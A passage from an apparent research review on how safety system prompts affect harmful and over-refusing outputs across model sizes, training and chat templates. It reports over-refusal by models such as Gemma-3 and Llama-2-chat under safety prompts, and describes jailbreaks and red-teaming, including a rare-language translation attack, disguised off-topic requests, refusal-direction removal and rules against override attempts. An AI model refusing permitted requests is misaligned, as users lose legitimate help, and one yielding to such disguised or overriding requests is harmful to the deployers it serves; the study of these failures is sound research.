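Judges make more mistakes on harder answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models, most of them given under attack. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than chance. Their accuracy also varied by model. On plain requests, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Answers from smaller models were slightly harder to judge, so judge error could distort comparisons of how much small and large models benefit from safety prompts.

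These figures overstate how often judges err on ordinary tests. The humans labelled only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so the set leaves out the many clear refusals that any judge gets right. The study also found that judges often make the same mistakes as one another. This seems at odds with the accuracy of Xu and colleagues' panel of judges, although a panel can get the overall rate right if its mistakes on single answers cancel out.

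*A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test answers given under a defence, and a safety prompt may well change how judges behave. The paper cites earlier work in which starting an answer with an apology shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Safety prompts tend to produce apologies, so part of a measured gain could come from a change of tone.

The requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that many were harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activity, only one clearly broke the policy it was meant to break. When a safety prompt makes a model refuse harmless requests like these, the benchmark counts over-refusal as a safety benefit.

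### Models too weak to cause harm

A weak model may look safe because it can't do what the user asks. In an example from Vidgen and colleagues, Flan-T5, a small model with 3 billion weights, answered a request for bomb-making instructions by saying to mix a few chemicals together. The annotators did not count this answer as unsafe, nor did they count garbled or irrelevant replies as unsafe. Vicuna often continued the user's text instead of answering it, and the annotators had to decide case by case whether the continuation was harmful.

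A crude judge can overstate how often attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues tested three models with a jailbreak that translates requests into languages rare in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% under a keyword rule, but 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing each answer was. When the researchers read Vicuna's 50 final answers, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The attack ranked first of eight under the keyword rule and last under the language model's scores.

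Stricter judges also give different results. On the same 50 requests to Vicuna, with no jailbreak, the keyword rule gave an unsafe rate of 30%, a trained classifier 4% and the scoring model 24%. A safety prompt could therefore lower Vicuna's unsafe rate by at most 30, 4 or 24 percentage points, depending on the judge.

Human labellers also disagree about whether a failed attempt to comply counts as harmful. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* marked an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even when its instructions would not have worked. Under that rule, Flan-T5's bomb answer might well count as unsafe, which would raise the model's baseline rate of unsafe answers and leave more for a safety prompt to prevent. If the prompt then led the model to refuse, annotators using this rule would record a benefit, while annotators who don't count failed attempts as harmful would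 record no change.

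## Whether size or prior safety training drives the benefit

Large models from major developers have usually had more safety training than small ones, so comparing models across the market can't show whether size or safety training makes a safety prompt work. Experiments that change one and hold the other roughly constant are more informative. They suggest that a model needs a minimum level of ability to act on a safety prompt, and that small models used to fall below it. Above that minimum, prior safety training seems to matter at least as much as size, though the evidence is thinner.

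Size could help in two ways that don't depend on refusal training. Larger models generally follow instructions more reliably, and they have learned more from their pretraining text about what people consider harmful. With both the knowledge and the instruction following, a model might obey an instruction to refuse illegal requests without any refusal training.

### One family at two sizes

The clearest recent comparison of size comes from *Jais 2* (2026), a report on two open Arabic-language models with 8 and 70 billion weights. A university in Abu Dhabi and the companies Cerebras and Inception trained both from scratch. The report describes one training recipe for both models, including 116,000 question-and-answer pairs meant to teach safe responses.

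The developers tested both models on about 5,800 Arabic questions, with and without a safety prompt. Around 2,700 questions covered general risks such as misinformation and malicious uses, and the rest covered politics, history and culture in the Arab world. GPT-5 judged the answers, rating the regional ones twice, once from the government's perspective and once from the opposition's. *Jais 2* reports the percentage of safe answers, which the table converts to unsafe rates.

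| Questions | 8 billion weights: no prompt → prompt | 70 billion weights: no prompt → prompt | Relative reduction: 8 billion, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| General risks | 19.2% → 15.5% | 17.2% → 12.0% | 19%, 30% |
| Regional, government perspective | 9.8% → 6.2% | 11.3% → 0.9% | 36%, 92% |
| Regional, opposition perspective | 5.0% → 1.7% | 6.7% → 0.2% | 67%, 97% |
| Average | 11.3% → 7.8% | 11.7% → 4.4% | 31%, 63% |

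The two models had almost the same average baseline, so the choice of formula doesn't affect which one gained more. The larger model's average unsafe rate fell by 7.4 percentage points and the smaller model's by 3.6, and the odds ratios are 2.9 and 1.5. *Jais 2* concludes that larger models make better use of safety guidance. (Its text puts the larger model's reduction at more than two-thirds, slightly above the 63% that its averages give.)

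Most of the larger model's advantage came from the political questions. On general risks, which are closer to what other studies test, it gained only 1.5 points more than the smaller model. That is about one standard error, the typical gap that chance alone would produce, so the general questions are weak evidence that size matters.

The safety prompt's wording may explain the large gains on political questions. Its Arabic version tells the model to stay neutral on political and cultural topics, answer briefly and in general terms, and avoid naming any party or viewpoint. The published English version leaves this out, but the developers probably used the Arabic one because the test was in Arabic. The judge accepted either a refusal or an inoffensive answer, so a model could score well by following this instruction closely, regardless of what it understood about harm. The 70-billion-parameter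 model seems to have followed it almost perfectly. The developers didn't measure how the prompt affected harmless questions, so some of the gain may come from the model becoming more evasive.

### Prompted models at Anthropic, 2021 and 2022

Anthropic had studied the effect of size earlier, using models with no safety training. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave base models with up to 52 billion weights a prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. This was not a safety prompt in the usual sense, and none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing anything.

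The models continued 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic pieces of text, and an automatic detector scored the toxicity of what they wrote. Without the conversations in the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text. Adding the conversations lowered toxicity, and on the toxic pieces the reduction grew with model size and was larger at about 12 billion weights. With the conversations, larger models were also better at picking the harmless answer from a pair, although the conversations included no examples of making such a choice.

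On two sets of programming problems, adding the conversations to the prompt lowered the scores of the smaller models but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Askell and colleagues presume that the extra text confused the smaller models. If so, small size could also limit the benefit of a safety prompt, because a model confused by extra text is unlikely to apply an instruction in that text well.

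A year later, the same company found that the benefit disappeared when people deliberately tried to provoke the models. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 crowdworkers to make an AI assistant say harmful things and collected 38,961 attempts. Each worker talked to a randomly assigned model without knowing which one it was. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion weights and came in four versions:

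- a plain model, with one example conversation to make it act as an assistant
- a prompted model, using the 14 conversations
- a filtered model, which wrote 16 answers so that a scoring model could pick out the least harmful
- a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)

The prompted models were no harder to provoke than the plain ones at any size. On an automatic harmlessness score, the largest plain model did slightly better than the largest prompted one. Only the RLHF models became harder to provoke as they grew. The filtered models were the hardest to provoke overall, but often because they gave evasive answers.

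Ganguli and colleagues were surprised by the prompted models' results and suggest that the fixed texts in the toxicity test were less hostile than the crowdworkers. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. With fixed text, a large base model could imitate a well-behaved assistant from examples alone, but that imitation gave no measurable protection against people pushing for harmful answers. Training did protect against them, and it protected larger models more.

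### Varying size and training together

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) made the most direct attempt to separate the effect of size from that of training, in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They tested models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion weights, and at each size compared versions saved after 50 to 1,000 steps of RLHF. They asked each version questions with and without a written instruction, which in one test was "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes."

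The experiment measured stereotyping and discrimination rather than compliance with harmful requests, and its three tests gave different results.

The first test measured stereotyping with questions that the given facts could not answer. In one, a grandfather and grandson were trying to book a taxi by app, and the model had to say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. A bias score of 0 means no stereotyping, and 1 means that every definite answer matched a stereotype. Without the instruction, the score stayed near 0 for models below 22 billion weights and reached about 0.20 in larger ones. The instruction cut the 175-billion-weight model's score by about 43%, or by 84% if the model first wrote out how to avoid bias.

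Ganguli and colleagues conclude that models become able to respond to such an instruction at 22 billion parameters. But the smaller models had almost no bias to remove on this test, a floor effect.

The second test avoids that problem because all the models had similar room to change. Models filled in a missing pronoun in sentences about workers such as nurses, and the researchers measured how closely the models' use of "her" tracked the real share of women in each occupation. Without the instruction, the correlation was about 0.6 at every size. The instruction lowered it only in models with at least 22 billion weights. This is the study's best evidence that size matters by itself, because all the models compared had the same 50 steps of RLHF. More RLHF made no clear difference at any size.

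In the third test, the model advised a law professor on whether to admit a student to a class, and the researchers changed only the student's race. With the instruction, the 175-billion-parameter model's bias reversed as training increased. After 50 steps, the model was still 15 points less likely to recommend a Black student than a white one. The gap closed at about 600 steps, and after 1,000 steps the model favoured Black students by 10 points. The same instruction was too weak after light training and overcorrected after heavy training, much as a safety prompt can cause over-refusal in a model that already refuses a lot.

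On two of the three tests, RLHF made the most difference in the largest models. The stereotype score fell with more RLHF at 175 billion parameters, especially when the instruction was present, and the admissions results changed most above 22 billion. Size and training therefore seem to amplify each other, so it may not be possible to attribute the benefit to either one alone.

The experiment's RLHF aimed to make the models helpful in conversation, so more steps gave them more practice at doing what people ask, but not necessarily at refusing, which matters for safety prompts. The results show that an instruction works better on a large model that is good at following instructions, but they don't show whether refusal training adds to that benefit.

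### Smaller models catch up

Later tests found a benefit in models below the threshold of 22 billion weights. In *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) repeated the stereotype and pronoun tests on seven models with 355 million to 70 billion weights. Every model with at least 3.8 billion weights became fairer when instructed to avoid bias. A model with 1 billion weights became less fair, and the two smallest could not answer in the required form.

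The model at the new threshold was Microsoft's Phi-3, which had safety training. It beat all three Llama-2 models on the stereotype questions, even the one with 70 billion weights, both with and without the instruction. Liu and colleagues credit Phi-3's lead to its safety training. But Phi-3 also came from a different company, was newer and was trained on different data, so the comparison is only suggestive. Llama-2 is the only family in which different sizes can be usefully compared, because the two smallest models, both versions of GPT-2, failed to answer properly.

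The experiment also varied how specific the instruction was. A general request to avoid gender stereotyping helped. Mentioning stereotypes about occupations helped the smaller models further, but added little for the 70-billion-weight model, which was already close to unbiased. When the instruction told models to use the pronoun "they", every model with at least 3.8 billion weights scored perfectly. Small models may therefore need a more explicit safety prompt to get the same benefit, because they are worse at working out what a general instruction requires.

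Liu and colleagues then asked the models to give biased answers. Safety training gave only partial protection. The Llama-2 models with 7 and 70 billion weights became more biased on every test, and Phi-3 did so on two kinds of stereotype question but not on the pronoun test. A model that follows instructions well responds to a deployer's safety prompt, but it may not reject a harmful prompt.

Researchers also disagree about why models can respond to such instructions. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues believe that large models have learned concepts such as discrimination well enough to apply them. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) disputes this, arguing from tests of models' behaviour and internal states that they are not morally sensitive and make poor use of outside feedback. A safety prompt can help in either case, but if the second view is right,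 the benefit may not extend to harms that the prompt doesn't describe.

The fall from 22 to 3.8 billion weights in less than two years makes it unlikely that any fixed number of weights is necessary. Size is more plausibly a proxy for the ability to follow instructions, which newer small models have gained through better training. This also fits the 59-model study, in which similarly sized models from different families responded very differently to the Self-Reminder.

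### Size and the baseline

Size could also affect the benefit indirectly, by changing how unsafe a model is before anyone adds a prompt. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested whether size affects safety in 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion weights. They did not test safety prompts. They ranked the models by average attack success rate across five sets of harmful requests, using the worst result from several attacks on each set.

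One study found that a model's ability to reason before answering and the way its developer trained it mattered more than its size. The safest model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which did better than the version with 120 billion weights. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B was less safe than the older, smaller Llama-3.1-8B. A 14-billion-weight Mistral model from December 2025 had a much lower attack success rate than a 7-billion-weight one from 2023, which fits better with changes in training than with a doubling in size.

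Li and colleagues also found that distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can undo earlier safety training. Models that DeepSeek distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were consistently less safe than the models DeepSeek had started with, which were the same size. Based on these results, a deployer cannot estimate from size alone how much a safety prompt could help.

### One size, different safety training

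A small student experiment instead held size constant by comparing two 8-billion-parameter models derived from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B had little safety training beyond what its original model had, while RealSafe-R1-8B had additional training in refusing harmful requests.

The student wrote three system prompts: a few sentences asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, a list of eight principles, and a list of about 30 specific rules. The student ran each model with each prompt alone, with every combination of them and with no system prompt, for a total of eight conditions. The tests used 200 toxic requests, 200 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones and 100 exam questions.

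With suitable prompts, the DeepSeek model came within 5% of RealSafe's refusal rate on the toxic requests. It also refused fewer harmless requests, about half as many as RealSafe on the harder ones and between a fifth and a tenth as many on the easier ones. The prompts apparently achieved most of the effect of the safety training, which suggests that a safety prompt can work without heavy safety training.

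The prompts had much less effect on RealSafe's over-refusal. This may be weak evidence of how responsive the model was, because it refused 98% to 100% of the harder harmless requests and had almost no room to refuse more. RealSafe is also a poor basis for judging safety training in general, because more careful training would not have made it refuse nearly every borderline request.

The experiment has other limits:

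- **The models had different origins.** The DeepSeek model was built on Qwen3 and RealSafe on Llama 3.1, so the gap between them reflects more than safety training.
- **The sample was small.** The student ran each condition three times, and the over-refusal rates varied so much between runs that the student did no significance tests.
- **Answers had a length limit.** The DeepSeek model often ran out of space before finishing an exam answer, so the scores understate its ability. The limit may also have affected some of the refusal results.

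*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), a study of where refusal is located inside a model, used a better-matched pair, RealSafe-R1-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both have the same architecture and size, but RealSafe was trained on about 15,000 safety examples, roughly 10,000 of them plain harmful queries and 5,000 jailbreaks. Running the student's prompts on this pair would remove the difference in origins.

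### Base models are no longer a blank slate

Many recent base models refuse some harmful requests even before their developers give them instruction and safety training, so they are not an ideal test of whether a safety prompt can work without safety training. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested three base models on 200 harmful requests. The Qwen model refused 97.5% of them, the Llama model 47.5% and the Ministral model 29.5%. The paper suggests that developers now filter harmful material out of the text they train on, or add examples of safe behaviour to it.

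Changing the pretraining text can have a large effect. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compared a standard base model with one whose developers had built safety into pretraining. When harmful requests were rewritten as text for the model to continue, attacks succeeded 44% of the time on the standard model and 11% of the time on the other.

The Qwen base model already refused almost everything, so a safety prompt that made it refuse everything would provide little evidence about prompts. A Ministral base model would be a better test, but it had also learned some refusal. Askell and colleagues' 2021 models had probably learned less, because the web then contained very little text from chatbots declining requests. Their results with the 14 conversations may therefore be better evidence about models without safety training than a similar test on a current base model, even though the conversations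 were not a written instruction.

### Models that have lost their refusals

Another approach is to try to remove a trained model's refusals. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* compared four small open models with versions edited to remove the internal direction linked to refusal. On one set of harmful requests, the editing cut Qwen's refusal rate from 96% to 6% and Mistral's from 95% to 47%, but Gemma's only from 98% to 75% and Llama's only from 98% to 79%. A researcher who tested a safety prompt on these four "uncensored" models would therefore be testing it on models with different amounts of safety training left.

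The study tested safety prompts only on agents built on the intact models, so its results don't cover the edited ones. They do allow a rough comparison by size. Across two sets of harmful requests and three kinds of agent, the prompts raised average refusal rates by about 14 percentage points for Gemma (4 billion weights), 10 for Llama (3 billion), 9 for Qwen (3 billion) and 6 for Mistral (7 billion). Without the prompts, the average rates were similar, between 67% and 75%. The largest model gained least, but the individual rates have margins of error of up to about 12 points, so the true order could easily be different.

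The uncensored Dolphin models can help show how size affects the safety behavior that survives uncensoring. Abu Shairah and colleagues gave 550 harmful instructions, without a safety prompt, to these models and to ordinary chat models built on the same base models, and measured the share each model handled safely.

| Foundation | Ordinary chat model | Dolphin version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 79.5% | 23.5% |
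| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion weights | 89.8% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 98.2% | 65.8% |

The smallest model had the lowest rate in both versions and the largest gap between them. With three underlying models from two companies, this pattern could reflect the developers' training as easily as size. Still, it shows that larger models can retain more safety than smaller ones even after someone has trained them all to be unsafe.

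The same researchers found that, without a safety prompt, the 3-billion-parameter Dolphin model's internal states for harmful and harmless instructions overlapped heavily. When a system prompt told the model to reject harmful requests, the two groups moved apart. Zheng and colleagues found that in ordinary chat models the groups were already separate without a safety prompt. In a model that has lost much of its safety training, a prompt may have to restore the distinction between harmful and harmless requests before the model can refuse the right ones.

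Abu Shairah and colleagues don't report how often the Dolphin models refused with the prompt alone, so the clearer separation may not have led to many more refusals. The closest evidence on behaviour is still the three pairs of small models in the 59-model study, where the version that was easier to attack also gained less from the Self-Reminder.

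## Why some models ignore or misapply safety instructions

A model may ignore a safety prompt and keep answering harmful requests, as MobileLLaMA did with the Self-Reminder, or misapply it and refuse harmless ones, as medgemma-4b-it did. Some models ignore safety prompts because their refusal training was weak. But models with plenty of refusal training also disregard system prompts, either because their chat template has no place for them or because the models give them no more weight than the user's message.

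### Templates with no system prompt

A chat template labels each part of the text by its source, so that a model can tell a user's message from its own earlier replies. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, which covers the open Gemma models up to the third generation, lists only two roles, user and model, with no support for a system role, and advises developers to put their instructions at the start of the first user message. A safety prompt for Gemma 3 therefore sits in the same turn as the user's request, and the format doesn't mark which part the deployer wrote.

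Newer versions of Gemma and DeepSeek-R1 have added support for system prompts. The template in Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* has a separate system turn. DeepSeek advised users of the original DeepSeek-R1 to "avoid adding a system prompt" and to put all instructions in the user's message, but NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-R1-0528* lists system prompt support among the changes in the May 2025 update.

Studies that put the same safety prompt in every model's system prompt may therefore underrate models that never learned to use system prompts. The student experiment on two DeepSeek derivatives could have this problem. DeepSeek released its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the updated R1, while RealSafe's developers started from an earlier-generation model, so the student's system prompts may have suited one model better than the other.

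A safety prompt can still help models that have no system role. The 59-model study found that the Self-Reminder, which wraps the user's message and so doesn't need a system role, helped the Gemma family. The Gemma models it tested included Gemma-3-1B, which has no system role. Having a system role also doesn't guarantee that a model will keep to its system prompt better. Llama 3 has one but did worse than Gemma 3 in a test of this, described below.

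### Ranking the deployer above the user

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of a model's instructions to determine which one the model should follow when they conflict. OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, puts the developer's message above the user's. A safety prompt depends on this ranking because a harmful request asks for something the deployer has forbidden. If a model gives both messages equal priority, it may follow the more specific or more recent one.

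Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested the ranking with rules that a program can check. They combined 100 ordinary writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory rules, putting one rule in the system prompt and the other in the user message. For example, the system prompt might require at least ten sentences while the user asked for fewer than five. They also tested each pair with the rules swapped, for a total of 1,200 test items, and wrote a longer, more realistic version of each item.

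When a rule had no competing instruction, the six models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When the user contradicted it, the share of answers that obeyed only the system prompt fell to 9.6% for Qwen, 10.1% for Llama 8B, 16.4% for Llama 70B, 29.9% for Claude, 40.8% for GPT-4o and 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. The remaining answers followed the user's rule or neither. The larger model obeyed the system prompt more often in the Llama family but less often in OpenAI's.

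Telling models that they must always follow the rule in the system prompt helped some much more than others. On the short tasks, it raised obedience from 14.2% to 31.7% for Llama 70B and from 47.0% to 63.8% for GPT-4o, but only from 10.1% to 11.8% for Qwen. Even when Llama 70B pointed out the conflict between instructions, which it did in about a fifth of its answers, it obeyed the system prompt only 31% of the time.

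These rules are a harsh test of the hierarchy because a user who wants a short blog post is making a reasonable request, and a model could treat the deployer's sentence count as a default that the user may change. A model has less reason to treat a ban on harmful content as a default.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested system prompts that forbade things like naming a competitor, discussing a certain topic, revealing customer data or calling a particular tool. The user then asked for exactly what was forbidden. The benchmark ran 499 of these conflicts five times each on 32 model configurations, and on average the models obeyed the system prompt 84.6% of the time. They passed 96.6% of control tests, which kept the rule but made a request compatible with it, so most failures came from the conflict and not from an inability to follow the rule.

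The table lists one model from each of ten families. The last column covers 99 conflicts in which the user directly asked the model to break the rule, first with the rule stated plainly and then with added wording, such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override it.

| Model | Obeyed system prompt, all conflicts | Plain rule → strengthened rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.3% | 98.4% → 100% |
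| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.5% | 96.5% → 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B (reasoning on) | 95.6% | 93.5% → 100% |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning on) | 92.7% | 96.4% → 96.1% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 80.1% → 99.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 73.8% → 96.0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 60.9% → 85.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73.9% | 64.5% → 86.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 70.1% → 88.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 33.1% → 70.6% |

GPT-4o scored 85.7% on this benchmark, about twice its score in the earlier test, so percentages from the two tests are not comparable. The order of families is more consistent, with OpenAI's models near the top both times and Qwen at or near the bottom. Family is still an imperfect guide, since GLM 4.7 Flash, a smaller relative of GLM 5, had the lowest score of all, 56.4%.

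Stronger wording helped most where obedience was low. Qwen 3 235B gained 37.5 points but still broke the strengthened rule 29% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7 never broke it. More demanding wording can also lower scores. In a third version, McCauley and colleagues also required the model to refuse in set words, and DeepSeek V3.1's pass rate dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%. A pass required both keeping the rule and giving the set refusal, so the drop does not show that the model broke the original rule more often.

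Models also followed the rule less often when the user asked indirectly for something it forbade. Average compliance fell only from 85.8% to 83.1%, but Grok 4.20 with reasoning on fell from 96.3% to 86.3%. When a request is indirect, the model has to recognise that an ordinary-looking task would break the rule, and many harmful requests are indirect in this way.

How well a model obeys depends on what the rule covers. On average, models kept to rules about topics and opinions 93.8% of the time but obeyed a ban on all tool calls only 53.2% of the time. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 95.4% on topics and opinions and 41.3% on which tools it could use. This unevenness may also explain the odd results of its successor, DeepSeek V3.2, in the GAP benchmark. A safety prompt for a chatbot is mostly a rule about topics, so a model with a low overall score on the hierarchy may still follow it, but agents are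 a greater concern because they act through tools.

Differences in training could plausibly cause these gaps, but neither study shows this directly. Both compare finished models from companies that also differ in many other ways. Geng and colleagues also tried fine-tuning as a remedy and report only modest gains.

### Keeping to an assigned task

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) tested the same ability in a more realistic setting. They turned 20 open models from six families into 21 assistants, each with one job, such as booking medical appointments or answering bank customers' questions. The system prompt described the job, listed allowed and forbidden requests, gave a reply to use for off-topic requests and showed examples. It also told the model how to resist attempts to talk it out of its role.

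Each assistant received 50 allowed questions per language and 3,351 off-topic ones, mostly exam questions about subjects like mathematics. Another model then rewrote the off-topic questions to look like part of the assistant's job. In one example, the appointment assistant refuses a question about fractions, then answers it when the user presents it as part of a compliance audit. Because the off-topic questions were harmless, ordinary refusal training could not help, and the assistants could refuse them only by following the system prompt.

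If A is the share of allowed questions that a model accepts, and R is the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised off-topic questions, the score is

2 × A × R / (A + R)

This average sits close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything or by answering everything.

In the main English comparison, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model scored 80.0%, Qwen-3 with 235 billion parameters 77.8%, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 73.3%, Phi-4 70.3% and Gemma-3 27B 63.8%. Llama 3 scored lowest, with 53.9% for the 70-billion-parameter version and 23.8% for the 8-billion one. The 8-billion version accepted almost every allowed question but refused only 25% of the plain off-topic questions and under 2% of the disguised ones.

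Qwen also did poorly in both tests of direct conflict, so its strong result here suggests that a detailed system prompt with examples can make up for a weak hierarchy. But even Qwen-3 235B refused only 29% of the disguised questions, and the best Mistral model rejected more than a quarter of the allowed ones.

Lei and colleagues thought that the user's question, coming right before the answer, weakened the effect of the system prompt. They tried adding a sentence after the question that told the model to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and then answer appropriately. The table shows the English results. (For Phi-4 and Mistral, the starting scores are one to two points higher than in the main comparison.)

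| Model | Accepted allowed questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% → 98.3% | 4.2% → 85.4% | 53.9 → 95.0 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.6% → 86.2% | 24.0% → 96.8% | 65.1 → 91.9 |
| Phi-4 15B | 95.1% → 84.4% | 27.8% → 80.0% | 71.9 → 86.8 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% → 79.7% | 76.4% → 99.3% | 81.0 → 88.7 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% → 98.2% | 63.4% → 73.4% | 89.0 → 91.9 |
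| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% → 56.6% | 37.3% → 93.8% | 79.9 → 71.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7% → 37.1% | 18.2% → 69.3% | 63.9 → 51.2 |

Llama, Qwen and Phi recovered the most. Llama's result was the most striking. It answered nearly every disguised question until a one-sentence restatement of the instruction was added, then refused most of them, with almost no loss on allowed questions. The model could recognize that the questions were off-topic but had not acted on the system prompt. The same restatement raised Llama's score by 35 points or more in Chinese and Hindi.

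A second method was to ask the model to reduce the question to its simplest form before responding. It helped Llama and Qwen less than the restatement did, but it raised every score in the table except Gemma's, which fell by 6 points. Llama gained 23 points, Qwen 18 and Phi 17, while Mistral, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 3 or 4 each.

Ignoring the system prompt once makes a model more likely to ignore it again. In a two-turn test of the human resources assistant, Lei and colleagues first asked a disguised off-topic question that the model was known to answer, then a new off-topic question. Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate dropped from 99.6% to 53.0% on plain off-topic questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% on disguised ones. Mistral kept refusing plain questions, but its refusal rate on disguised ones fell from 92.9% to 29.2%. A safety prompt tested on single messages may therefore look more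 reliable than it would be in a long conversation.

Reasoning before answering has inconsistent effects. The 30-billion-weight Qwen-3 scored 88.6% with thinking, the highest of any open model, and 65.1% without it. The 32-billion-weight Qwen-3 fell from 71.6% to 34.2% with thinking. In *IH-Benchmark*, reasoning raised Grok 4.20's obedience from 71.7% to 92.7%. Extra reasoning gives a model a chance to recall the rules, but it can also lead the model to justify an exception. Lei and colleagues attribute the drops in their test to this second effect.

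### How a safety prompt spills over onto harmless requests

Restating the instruction made Gemma-3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite perform worse because they misapplied it and began refusing questions that the system prompt allowed. Gemma refused 63% of these questions, up from 26%.

A likely explanation is the shift that Zheng and colleagues measured, in which a safety prompt moves harmful and harmless questions alike towards refusal. They compressed each model's internal state, a list of thousands of numbers, to four and fitted a formula that predicts how likely the model is to refuse from this compressed state x:

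log-odds of refusal = w · x + b

If a safety prompt moves the model's state by s, the log-odds of refusal (the natural logarithm of the odds) rises by w · s, where w is the direction in which refusal becomes more likely. The movement along w was especially clear for harmful questions, which is why a prompt can help more than it hurts.

A safety prompt's effect on harmless questions depends on how close the model already is to refusing them. Llama-2-chat's refusal rate on such questions rose from 4% to 21% under its official safety prompt, an increase of about 1.85 in log-odds. The same increase would take a model that refuses 0.1% of harmless questions to only about 0.6%. This calculation treats all harmless questions as equally close to refusal, which they are not, but it shows how a prompt can have the same internal effect on two models and cause over-refusal only in the one with heavier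 safety training.

No wording of the safety prompt is free of side effects, though some are better than others. Llama-2-chat refused 10% of the harmless questions under a shortened version of its official prompt, half as many as under the full version. Codellama-instruct refused about 20% under both.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied what triggers these refusals in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*. They used GPT-4 to write 300 safe questions containing words from a list of over a thousand sensitive words, and checked the questions by hand. They also used the safe questions from XSTest, an earlier set that pairs safe questions, such as how to kill a Python process, with dangerous ones.

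Eight open models received the new set and XSTest with and without a safety system prompt. With the prompt, the average share of safe questions refused rose from about 14% to 28% on the new set and from about 21% to 37% on XSTest. Every model refused more on both sets with the prompt.

The increase in refusals varied by model. On the new set, the three Llama-2 chat models refused 17% to 25% of the questions without the safety prompt and 46% to 57% with it. Vicuna-7B, which has the same size and base model as the smallest of them but much less safety training, went from 11.7% to 14.3%. This supports the idea that existing refusal training makes misapplication worse. XSTest supports it less, because refusals there rose by 16 points for Llama-2-7B and 15 for Vicuna-7B. Mistral-7B's reported rise on XSTest, from 4.4% to 44.8%, is hard to trust. Its refusals rose by less than six points on the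 other set, and InternLM-7B has exactly the same figure of 44.8%, so one of the two may be a misprint.

To find out why models misapply safety instructions, Shi and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B to classify sentences as safe or unsafe and measured how much each word contributed to the classification. A word like "kill" contributed about as much in a safe sentence as in an unsafe one. Adding a safety prompt increased its contribution in every layer. The prompt made the models pay more attention to an alarming word but did not make them better at understanding the rest of the sentence.

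The safety prompt also made stock refusals, such as an apology for being unable to help, a more expected reply to the safe XSTest questions. The perplexity of these refusals, a measure of how unexpected the text is to a model, fell from 83.0 to 21.9 for Llama-2-7B and from 35.9 to 26.8 for Vicuna-7B.

The researchers also tried to cancel the prompt's effect directly. They ran each question with and without the safety prompt, multiplied the difference between the model's scores for each possible next word by 2.5, and subtracted the result from the scores with the prompt. Refusals on XSTest fell to an average of 4.8%, well below the level without any prompt. So the prompt's changes to the next-word scores largely make refusal more likely.

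All these models date from 2023, and newer ones generally handle harmless requests better when a rule is in force. McCauley and colleagues ran control tests in which the user's request was compatible with the system prompt. GPT-5.4 passed 99.5% of them, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 99.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1 had the lowest score at 86.8%. But those requests were not chosen to look alarming, so the controls would miss many of the mistakes that Shi and colleagues found.

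Some newer models still misapply safety instructions, including Gemma-3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemma's template may be one reason. It puts the system prompt in the user's turn, so an instruction to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt may be confusing. But Gemini accepts a separate system instruction and had the same problem, so the template cannot be the full explanation.

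The effect of a safety instruction also depends on the language of the conversation. The restated instruction slightly raised the share of allowed questions that Mistral 24B accepted in English, but cut it from 75.4% to 30.5% in Chinese and from 66.6% to 18.6% in Hindi. Gemma's overall score, by contrast, improved by 24 points in Chinese and 13 in Hindi. A deployer who tests a safety prompt only in English could miss a failure that affects most of its users.

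### Telling the two failures apart

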